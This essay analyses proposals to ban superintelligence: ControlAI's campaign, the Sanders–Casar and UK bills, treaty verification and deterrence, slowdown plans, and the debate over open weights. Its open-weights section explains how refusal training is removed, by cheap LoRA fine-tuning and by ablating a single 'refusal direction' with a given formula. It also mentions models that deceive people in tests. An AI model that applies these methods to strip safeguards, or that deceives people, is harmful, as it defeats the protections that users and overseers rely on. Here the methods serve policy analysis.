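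Miotti and colleagues put their chance of achieving an international ban at about 10% with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million. They admit that these figures are mostly gut feeling, but they list six things that would have to go well. The first is keeping a good working culture while growing very fast, and the last is an agreement that includes the United States and China, or else a coalition strong enough to deter whoever stays out. For all six to succeed with an overall probability of 10%, each would need, on average, a probability of

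0.1^(1/6) ≈ 68%

given that the earlier ones had succeeded. That seems high for the last one.

Progress in Canada has been faster. ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 MPs and senators there in just over nine months, more than a quarter of parliament. Samuel Buteau, who runs the Canadian campaign, briefed 34 of them in February 2026 alone. Miotti and colleagues present this as proof that an ordinary recruit can get good results, because Buteau, their only employee in the country, had no policy experience. But few new graduates have his background. He had been an AI researcher for more than ten years and had worked on AI safety with Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field.

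The briefings led to several parliamentary hearings on AI. At a Canadian House of Commons committee session, Leahy recommended that Canada prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil, because such a system could overpower even the country's national security apparatus. Alfour testified at the same session that he had helped to found ControlAI, so Miotti was not the only person from Conjecture involved in founding the group.

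ControlAI's Canadian statement goes further than the British one, which never mentions a ban. Its signatories want Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence. More than 30 MPs and senators supported it at its launch, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*, and Martin Champoux signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois MPs. Fewer politicians have signed in Canada than in Britain.

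### ControlAI's draft and the Sanders–Casar bill

ControlAI has drafted an American bill and shown it to congressional offices in both parties. In a single sentence of his LBC column, Miotti said it would prohibit the development of superintelligence and let other AI development for defence and competitiveness continue. He did not define superintelligence or specify penalties or an enforcing agency. ControlAI also supports the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July 2026. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, published by Lieu's office, regulators could respond to a threat by slowing a model down, limiting access to it, suspending it or shutting it down.

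The best-known American proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. ControlAI does not seem to have written it, and Ji now accepts that the group was only consulted. In his column, Miotti calls the British bill "ControlAI's UK bill" but claims no credit for the American one, and the sponsors' announcement does not mention the group.

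The bill's contents also suggest that someone other than ControlAI wrote it. The bill would pause all advanced AI development, while Miotti says his group's draft would not. Sanders had already introduced a bill in March 2026 for a moratorium on new data centres, a policy ControlAI rejects. ControlAI wants support from both parties, whereas Sanders and Casar are leading progressives who attack "Big Tech oligarchs" and propose a new government department.

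They announced the bill on 3 September and introduced it three weeks later, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It has four main parts:

- a permanent ban on superintelligence and on systems with certain "precursor" characteristics
- a pause on advanced AI development
- a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence
- a duty to seek international agreements against superintelligence

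The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches that figure after training on about 17 trillion tokens, by the usual rule of thumb. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with less than half that much computing. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year, which would help it keep up with better training methods.

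During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. Read literally, this would also stop a company from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous fault, unless the department allowed it. The pause would end only when the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. An administration could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or try to end it sooner by rushing out weak rules.

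Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that after the pause, companies would submit their plans to the department before development and would need its approval before public release. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution and a permanent end to its business. Sanders presented the bill as a way to make the companies keep their promises, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all said they would stop if their models outpaced their safeguards.

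### Two ways to define superintelligence

Sanders and Casar's first summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Matching humans is the usual definition of AGI, so the ban would have covered AGI as well. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If it was, the ban described in the summary would have applied to it.

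The sponsors had dropped the word "match" from their definition of superintelligence by the time they introduced the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives the definition as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

| | US bill | UK draft bill |
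|---|---|---|
| Test of intelligence | Exceeds humans across most fields | None |
| Test of power | Could destroy or disempower humanity | Could seriously damage national security by overcoming the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police |
| Are both tests necessary? | No, either is enough | Only the test of power exists |
| Treatment of precursors | Bans systems that have them | Punishes work designed to improve them |
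| Pause on large models | Yes, from 10²⁵ operations | No |
| Longest prison sentence | 20 years | Life |

The American and British bills would treat some systems differently. A research assistant that outdid humans in most fields but ran on a sealed computer would be illegal under the American bill, but a British court might find that it could not threaten anyone. A hacking program that could paralyse the police but do nothing else might be a superintelligence under the British draft but not under the American bill, which would treat its hacking ability as a precursor.

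The British test is closer to what the campaigners fear. The American test of intelligence is easier for voters to understand, but a court would have to decide what counts as "most fields" and which humans to compare the system with. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, includes both superhuman performance and long-term autonomous operation in its definition, according to Congress Docket. Neither the Sanders–Casar bill nor the British draft requires autonomy.

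### Would today's models be illegal?

In November 2026, Del Schlangen argued in the libertarian magazine Reason that the American bill would outlaw systems people already use. He objected less to its definition of superintelligence than to its list of six precursor characteristics, which includes the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these characteristics, including for a company's internal use.

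Schlangen then used the sponsors' own words against them. In September they had said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another characteristic on the list. If both statements are true, leading AI companies would be breaking the law as soon as it took effect, and their investors might be too, because the bill also covers funding. The list also includes deceiving humans, which language models have done in many tests.

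Schlangen's objection is right about the text, and people who face 20 years in prison shouldn't have to rely on a generous reading of it. A defender could answer that politicians describe technology loosely and that a court might read "automate" to mean doing all AI research without people, which present models do not do. The sponsors also wanted the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that they expected companies to repair many models rather than delete them. They could meet Schlangen's objection by setting a threshold for each characteristic and giving companies time to comply.

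The British draft mostly avoids this problem because it punishes deliberately or recklessly improving dangerous skills. A company could keep its existing models but would have trouble making better ones. Allowing those models would do little to hinder campaigners who want to stop progress towards superintelligence, unless the models can already build their successors.

This exception is becoming more important. Schlangen cites a METR estimate from early November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Two months earlier, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in its own pace.

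### Prospects after the November elections

The bill never had much chance in the Republican Congress that first received it. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that Yassamin Ansari, an original House sponsor, wants the party to take up the pause and the ban on its first day in control. Both bills are still in committee and will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

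President Trump could veto a new version, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Many Republicans would have to vote for a bill that creates a department and stops the country's leading AI companies from training new models. Landes also warns against reading the election as a vote against superintelligence. About 33 local measures to restrict data centres passed, but voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

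Casar seems to have drawn a similar conclusion about the full bill. In an interview released on 11 November, he suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. This would be much closer to ControlAI's priorities, because the first condition in A Narrow Path is a ban on AIs improving AIs. But his existing bill does not define recursive self-improvement, so the new one would need careful drafting. The Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously, but told Roll Call that it wanted a "more measured approach".

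### From national bans to an international one

If Congress passed a ban, a company could move to another country or a foreign rival could carry on, and the campaigners argue that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. A national ban could slow the race if it covered the leading companies, but other countries would eventually catch up. Both the British and American bills therefore oblige their governments to seek an international agreement.

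The campaigners have changed their idea of that agreement. In 2023 Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. A year later *A Narrow Path* proposed an international commission with inspectors. In September 2026 Miotti wrote that he did not want "a global regulator". He now proposes that a few strong countries ban superintelligence at home, make bilateral agreements with others, and together prevent anyone else from building it.

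Starting with a coalition avoids having to persuade almost 200 governments first. ControlAI wants to begin with the G7, because it considers these the most powerful countries that campaigners can influence democratically. Miotti and colleagues expect presidents, prime ministers and their officials to act only when they hear about the risk of extinction from many sources at once, such as legislators, the news, voters and their own families. They think most politicians have never heard the argument in plain words.

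Bilateral agreements become cumbersome as the coalition grows. If each of *n* countries had a separate agreement with every other, they would need

*n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2

agreements, or 21 for seven countries and 190 for 20. The countries would soon want a common text and a common team of inspectors, and at that point they would have much of the international body that Miotti says they don't need.

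### Checking compliance

Miotti would verify the agreements through "the leverage the West already holds over the chips and compute" that large training runs require. American and allied governments can limit how many advanced chips a country will have next year by refusing to sell to it, but that does not reveal what the country is doing with the chips it already has.

MIRI's draft agreement is more complete on this point. Scher and colleagues would have countries track AI chips and check how their owners use them so that inspectors could detect training runs above the agreed limits. The draft's ban on research also covers work that would make cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think these measures would be enough if governments adopted them today, though better methods could make them less effective later.

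How many chips could a country hide? Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, examines a related plan that aims to account for about 99% of the world's AI computing power. If the world had 20 million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, the missing 1% would be 200,000 chips. At 40% efficiency, with each chip capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, they could together perform

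200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 35 hours. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would take three and a half. The hidden chips would probably not all be in one place or belong to one country, and a data centre with 200,000 of them uses so much electricity that satellites could find it. But a tenth of that number, in an ordinary-looking industrial building, would still reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks.

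Friedman also argues that no inspection system removes the need for trust. Each side must trust the monitoring devices, the inspectors, the body that settles disputes and the other side's first declaration of its chips. It must also trust that inspectors will not steal commercial or military secrets. Much of the technology does not exist yet, and he notes that the plan's own assessment lists important parts of the work as not started or behind schedule. His criticism applies at least as strongly to ControlAI's ban, for which Miotti has given less detail about inspection.

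Lord Markham's fear of secret development is therefore reasonable, but a treaty can still be useful if cheating is slow, expensive and likely to be detected. It becomes much less useful once a few thousand chips are enough to develop superintelligence in secret, and nobody knows how soon that will be.

### Deterring a country that refuses

Miotti and colleagues admit that holdouts would require "an expensive combination of carrots and sticks". For the sticks, Miotti's column speaks only of "credible deterrence". MIRI's draft shows what deterrence might involve:

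1. Only members may own chips or chip factories that could lead to superintelligence without supervision.
2. Members help to stop development in other countries, or at least do not obstruct those who try.
3. They may impose sanctions and restrict a country's assets.
4. If nothing else works, they may carry out narrow cyber or military operations against a facility that is developing superintelligence.

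The last step goes beyond the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not authorise its members to bomb a reactor. Scher and colleagues justify the difference by pointing out that nuclear weapons already existed when countries signed that treaty, while their agreement has to prevent superintelligence from existing. They hope sanctions and inspections will make force unnecessary.

A threat of force may work against a small country, but a nuclear power would find it hard to believe. The coalition would have to convince Russia or China that it would attack a data centre and risk nuclear war. Taking that risk might be rational for a government certain that the data centre was about to cause human extinction, but governments rarely have such certainty, and the evidence would come from the same imperfect inspections.

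Some strategists think states will resort to force with or without a treaty. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a forecast by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers will sabotage a rival that races to superintelligence, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with strikes on data centres and power plants. If they are right, the threat of sabotage already restrains the race, though in a very dangerous way. With a treaty, countries would at least know in advance what would provoke an attack.

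A more immediate difficulty for ControlAI's preferred coalition is that the United States might refuse to join. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by Miotti's circle, proposes that countries such as Britain, Canada and Germany act together without waiting for the superpowers. Otherwise they would have to ally with one superpower and hope that it respected their independence after winning, a gamble the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager".

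Middle powers have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips. But the Netherlands restricted ASML's sales to China after American pressure, and many middle powers depend on the United States for their defence. It would be much harder for them to use the same controls against the United States.

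### China and the cost of stopping

Governments would find this easier if they wanted the ban out of self-interest. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

Whether that is true depends on what a government believes. Imagine that one country could build a superintelligence while all the others held back. Let *p* be the probability that it would kill everyone, *W* the value of what the country would gain if it did not, and *E* the value of everything the country would lose in an extinction. Building it is worthwhile only if

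(1 − *p*) × *W* > *p* × *E*

If the probability of extinction is 10%, the gain from building the system would have to be worth more than a ninth of everything the country has, including the lives of all its people. Few governments would knowingly take that bet. At a probability of one in a million, almost any gain would be enough. The calculation also changes if a rival is going to build the system anyway, because the country then faces the danger of extinction whether or not it joins the race.

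President Trump speaks as if *p* were close to zero. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Later that month, according to Roll Call, he told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America was far ahead of China. He also repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The Standard reports that his administration has ruled out mandatory licences for new models in an executive order. A president with these views won't give up the lead in exchange for an inspection system. His vice-president, J.D. Vance, has been less consistent, telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

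China has acknowledged some of the danger but has not promised to stop. In 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI. The American side called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The Chinese statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026).

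These statements are weak evidence that China would join a ban, but they are evidence that it would discuss one. If Trump is right that America is well ahead, China also has a reason to bargain, because a verified ban would keep it from losing the race. America would then have to give up more than China, so the objection that China would never agree may apply more strongly to the United States.

An American government that took the risk seriously would still have to consider what the country would lose under a ban. In his column, Miotti promises that AI for defence and competitiveness would continue, but he and his colleagues write in their appeal to donors that a ban would mean "significantly slowing down improvements in general-purpose AI" and giving up economic and military advantages. The appeal is more realistic, because the same general models write software, analyse intelligence and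 might one day automate AI research, so no law could stop progress towards superintelligence without affecting the other uses. Casar told reporters that some people in the industry oppose a compulsory American pause because of such losses unless other countries agree to one too. If every major power accepted the ban, none would fall behind the others, but all of them would lose some growth and some useful discoveries.

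### A ban or a slowdown

The closest alternative to a ban is slower progress in AI capabilities, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026), he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

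OpenAI had already proposed federal rules in June, in a blueprint for governing the most capable systems. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision. Three days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI went further and called for mandatory national regulation (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, September 2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, which are both trying to build superintelligence, has asked governments to ban it.

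The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published a more detailed plan in July. Its *AI 2040* scenario describes what the group wants to happen, which it calls Plan A. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when companies would otherwise have built it in 2030. *AI 2040* calls this "the least bad plan we currently know of".

Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown" and several companies in several countries move carefully and openly towards superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario, wants the companies to publish "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario,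 describes the joint regime with China as essential to the plan, because American officials will not slow down alone if they expect China to continue.

According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an account of an interview with Kokotajlo, the economy might double every year under Plan A. At that rate, it would be about 1,000 times as large after ten years. The plan would thus preserve many of the benefits that a strict ban gives up, but society would have to cope with enormous changes while the most dangerous research continued.

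Miotti says that slowing down "would do nothing" about extinction. Kokotajlo's answer is that more time gives people a better chance of solving the problems before superintelligence arrives. If researchers have a chance *r* of learning to control it in any given year, the chance that they succeed within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ

If *r* is 5%, ten extra years would give them a 40% chance, and 20 years a 64% chance. A delay would improve their chances unless *r* is zero. ControlAI itself proposes a 20-year ban in A Narrow Path on the assumption that research can make progress if it has time.

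Miotti's objection is much stronger against a slowdown with a fixed end. In the example, researchers would still have failed after ten years in six out of ten cases. Someone would then have to stop the companies just before they reached their goal, when the pressure to continue would be greatest, whereas under a ban the burden would fall on whoever wanted to end it. Amodei's first two steps also depend on the companies themselves, and Anthropic has already withdrawn one promise to pause.

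A ban can also be conditional. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. More than 136,000 people have signed, including Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Many supporters of a slowdown could accept this version, provided that research on control continued during the ban. The American bill is stricter because its ban is permanent unless Congress changes the law.

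Supporters of Plan A have a good counterargument, which is that no agreement lasts forever. If a complete ban collapsed, countries could use the chips made in the meantime for the rapid catch-up that Christiano warned of in 2023. Under a slowdown, governments and researchers would at least have learned from stronger systems. Countries in a ban could reduce the danger by destroying some of their chips and closing factories, but that would make the ban even more expensive to join.

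A ban with a low limit is easier to verify than a slowdown, because any very large training run breaks it. Under a slowdown, inspectors would have to distinguish permitted frontier research from research that was moving too fast, and companies would keep the staff and data centres needed to break the agreement. Either plan would have to begin with the United States and China letting each other check their chips. During the September visit, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, asked Trump and Xi for a similar agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

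## Open weights under the proposed ban, and the critics' answers

The campaigners oppose publishing the most powerful models because a published model is a file that anyone can copy, whereas inspectors can count chips and watch data centres. However, Leahy first became known for publishing models.

### Leahy's change of mind

Leahy has long thought that developers should hold some models back. In June 2019 he announced that he would release his copy of GPT-2, then decided against it. He explained in a blog post, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, that somebody would one day build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to agree on safety norms before then. A year later he co-founded EleutherAI, which later released its models.

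Leahy defended EleutherAI's releases in 2022 on *Episode 3* of a podcast by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. He said that training a large model is very expensive but experimenting on a finished one is cheap, so one release could help many academic and safety researchers. He also thought the releases added little danger. EleutherAI's largest model had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Leahy believed that 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper, because the paper showed that such a model was possible. He argued that if a few hackers could copy it, the Russian government certainly could.

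Leahy's hosts were more enthusiastic about openness than he was. The Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI*, which introduced the interview, called it a story about "hero hackers out to save the world". Leahy called the releases "net positive", but only for those models at that time. He said EleutherAI would never publish something unprecedented, such as a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody would know what it could do. He also conceded that some effects of the group's work might have been bad.

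By June 2023 Leahy was much more alarmed. He told Clearer Thinking that if certain future systems leaked, or if someone released them as open source, "everyone dies". He meant systems that do what their operators tell them, including harmful things, so his argument didn't depend on an AI rebelling. Conjecture's own design, Cognitive Emulation, would have been one of them. Such a system might be useful to careful people who followed a long safety manual, but Leahy expected others to strip out the safety measures and give it destructive goals. He wanted developers to protect it as a state protects its secrets, and he asked researchers to stop publishing their methods.

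Leahy's views on stopping AI changed more than his views on openness. In 2022 he thought that shutting down AI was "neither feasible nor desirable". In 2023 he wanted governments to stop the race to AGI. In between, OpenAI had released GPT-4, and hobbyists had built AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model plan and carry out tasks in a loop. Leahy expected a later version of such a program to end the world. He had always said that some models would be too dangerous to publish, and he now thought they were close. But he had also admitted in 2022 that it is very hard to predict what a new technology will do, which makes it hard to know which models are too dangerous to publish.

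The Compendium describes open release as an obstacle to control, but this is not its main criticism. The summary that Leahy, Alfour and colleagues posted with it does not mention open models. A Narrow Path would affect open models mainly through the licences it proposes.

### Why nobody can take a release back

A company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests, suspend users, fix faults and withdraw the model. It gives up these controls when it publishes the weights. Scott (2026), who is as critical of closed AI companies as of open ones, points out that nobody can retrieve, monitor or patch every copy.

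Safeguards inside the model do little to help either. Most developers train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can retrain it to comply. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did this to Meta's largest open chat model with one graphics chip and less than $200. The retrained model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests and largely kept its general abilities.

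There is also a method that needs no training. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that the habit of refusing takes a surprisingly simple form. As a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers averaged these lists over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *r* that represents refusal. To remove it, they replaced each list with

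*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *r*) *r*

which deletes the part of *h* that points along *r* and leaves the rest alone. This worked on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. A researcher who replied to Leahy and colleagues on LessWrong reported that it also works when a model acts as an agent. CFG's *can open weight models ever be safe* counts thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models on Hugging Face.

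Limits on training come too late for a published model, because somebody has already paid for the training. What a user needs is enough memory to hold the model:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

If users compress each parameter to four bits, which slightly reduces quality, a model with 70 billion parameters takes 35 gigabytes and fits on two good gaming cards. Kimi K2, a Chinese open model with a trillion parameters, takes about 500 gigabytes. That is too much for most hobbyists, but it fits on a server with eight H100s, half the size of the smallest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would monitor.

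A thief who copied a closed company's weights could do as much with them as someone who downloaded open ones. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* argues that an AGI would spread widely and eventually lose its guardrails whether it was leaked or openly released. A ban on publishing weights would therefore achieve little unless companies also protected them much better.

### Publishers, fine-tuners and hosts

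A Narrow Path would require developers to get a licence before training a model above a certain size and an approved safety case before deploying it. The effect on open weights is partly a matter of inference. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could include filters and monitoring in its safety case. A company that publishes the weights would have to show that the model stays safe even after strangers retrain it. Few large general models could pass, given how easily people remove safeguards. The regulator could later revoke the licence, but copies already downloaded would still work. Smaller models and narrow ones would be much easier to publish.

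ControlAI's May draft of the British bill has no clause on publishing or hosting weights, so a court would have to apply the bill's general offences.

Suppose a British company follows all the official precautions and publishes a general model. Publishing does not make the model better at hacking, so a prosecutor would probably accuse the company of recklessness rather than intent. Under clause 8, the presumption of a substantial risk also applies to activities "materially connected with" a material improvement in a precursor skill. If a stranger downloads the model and trains it to break into computers, a prosecutor could argue that the publication is connected with that improvement. The company would be guilty only if a reasonable person with its expertise would have held the model back. But the court must also consider whether the risk was foreseeable, and a company that knows about the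 uncensored models on Hugging Face could hardly deny that it was.

The law is clearer for a stranger who trains a downloaded model in Britain. Under the proposed ban, training the model on records of successful break-ins would be an activity "designed to produce a material improvement" in a precursor skill. The ban has no exception for hobbyists, and the maximum sentence would be life imprisonment.

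Someone who only removes a model's refusals might have a defence. A change counts under the bill only if it meaningfully increases the system's "capacity", and removing refusals adds no knowledge. A prosecutor could answer that a model that always refuses to hack cannot hack "independently", so removing the refusals creates the skill. If the court accepted the defence, the bill would not cover one of the most common ways of making an open model dangerous.

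The people who run a hosting site could be liable for what its users upload, because clause 22 covers individuals who share responsibility for someone else's offence or contribute to it. A manager who kept offering a model after learning that its maker had trained it illegally would struggle to claim ignorance. The clause doesn't extend to companies, so prosecutors could charge the site itself only under the general offences, for example by arguing that it recklessly facilitated the development of a superintelligence. Hugging Face has more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing open models. Hugging Face could not test them all thoroughly, so a cautious host might remove the most capable ones for British users.

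The Home Secretary could send an emergency direction only to someone who developed or operates the dangerous system. A site that just stores the files arguably does neither. The minister could still serve a suspension notice, but would first need reasonable grounds to believe that the site was breaking the law or likely to break it.

After a conviction for one of the main offences, the order to destroy the models involved would extend to "any copy, derivative, or backup". As written, this includes every version that other people have made from the model, and the draft provides no hearing for those who hold one innocently. But a British court can't enforce the order against a computer in another country, and it may not know about most of the copies in Britain. The clause also covers only items used in or produced by the development of a superintelligence. If a company was convicted of making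 an ordinary model better at hacking, its lawyers could argue that the order does not apply.

The bill does not cover work done wholly abroad, so a Chinese company could publish a model from China without committing an offence. A Briton could download the model and run it legally, as long as it was not itself a superintelligence. British companies would therefore face the legal risk of publishing models, while British users would keep access to foreign ones.

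The Sanders–Casar bill would reach further. According to Schlangen in Reason, it prohibits even possessing a system with one of the precursor characteristics, so anyone who had downloaded such a model would have to delete it. The bill's pause would also stop people from fine-tuning an open model trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. To enforce these rules against individuals, the government would have to find out what is on their computers, the kind of surveillance Miotti says early controls would avoid.

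### How much danger a release adds

Many researchers think the case against open weights compares them with the wrong thing. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that what matters is marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They propose six steps for anyone who claims that open models are dangerous:

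1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They examined earlier studies of misuse in areas such as biological weapons, hacking and disinformation, and found that most had skipped some of the steps. For example, a study might show that a chatbot explains how to make a pathogen, but not check whether the same information is available in a library. They were more willing to accept that open image generators had added to the harm from fake sexual images.

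Leahy used much the same reasoning in 2022 when he argued that GPT-Neo gave the Russian government nothing it could not build itself. But nobody has a superintelligence, so the first open release of one would add the whole risk.

Even if a company already had such a system, publishing it would add many more users. If each user has a small chance *q* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of *N* users does so is

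1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

If *q* is one in a million, 1,000 employees create a risk of about 0.1%, while a million people who download the model create a risk of 63%. This calculation explains why Leahy worried about a handful of people on Twitter who said they wanted to kill everyone, although real users are not equally dangerous and other people's AIs could help defend against an attack.

The marginal-risk test works better for models whose abilities are already familiar. Critics are right to demand evidence of extra harm before a government restricts those models. But a new ability may have no record of harm until after the model is released, when it is too late to reverse the release.

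Developers can do part of the test in advance, though. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers trained one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that this version was weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model, but perhaps slightly better at biology than other open models. OpenAI judged that acceptable and released the models without needing approval from any outside body. CFG complains that such decisions depend on the developer alone, with no shared standards. A licensing authority could require this kind of test without banning open weights.

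### The warning that closed models give

One argument for delaying a ban on open weights is that closed models usually reach new capabilities first. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones and expects the gap to last. If the closed models were safe, their makers could use those six months to prepare for what open models would soon be able to do. The writer doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run but would not use political capital to ban them now. He argues that nobody knows how to align AI, so the big companies do not have it under control in a way that hobbyists could spoil.

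The campaigners should find that last point persuasive. If, as they believe, nobody can control a superintelligence, the first one would be dangerous even on its developer's own servers, and that developer would probably be a closed company. A law that stopped only open releases would not address this greater danger.

But six months is a short time for a government. The British draft would give the Home Secretary that long just to set up a whistle-blower scheme. Open models may also be less than six months behind. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated that they lagged by about three months on average.

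A ban would remove much of this warning time. If the law stopped closed companies at a fixed limit, open developers could catch up, and within months the best published models might be about as capable as the best legal ones. Governments would then have to set the limit low enough to tolerate everyone having a model that capable. A limit that is safe for a few closely watched companies might be too high for models that anyone can alter. For example, A Narrow Path's remote-worker test would stop a developer from deploying a model that beats remote workers, but a published model just below that limit might exceed it after someone retrained it.

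### Who would hold the power

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that if only a few companies and governments have full access to the most powerful models, they will become far more powerful than everyone else. He also argued that people who want power will be the keenest to get into those institutions or steal from them. In his view, the maker of a general model cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it, because the model, like a computer or a pen, can serve good and bad purposes. Howard wanted the law to regulate what people do with AI instead of who may develop it.

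Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published on 31 October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, took a similar position. Its signatories, who included Yann LeCun, admitted that people can abuse open models but said they can abuse closed ones too. They described openness as "an antidote, not a poison", because it lets outsiders inspect the technology and new firms compete.

The campaigners can reply that they want no company to have superintelligence, so if a ban worked, nobody would gain the overwhelming power that Howard fears. This is a good answer about superintelligence, but not about the models just below it. Only a few rich companies can afford licences, inspections and the development of models that a regulator may refuse, and those companies would keep their weights closed. A Narrow Path would also create GUARD, an international laboratory with more advanced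 AI than anyone else could legally build. Member governments would control it, which is better than a private monopoly, but Howard's argument applies to governments too.

Scott argues from the left that open weights spread power less than their supporters suggest. A published model usually comes without its training data or full training code, so people can use it but not rebuild it. Running a large model for many users also requires chips and data centres owned by a few corporations. In July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter supporting open weights, and more than 270 had signed by early August. Scott notes that the signatories include Nvidia and the three biggest cloud companies. These companies sell what people need to run open models, so free models are good for their business.

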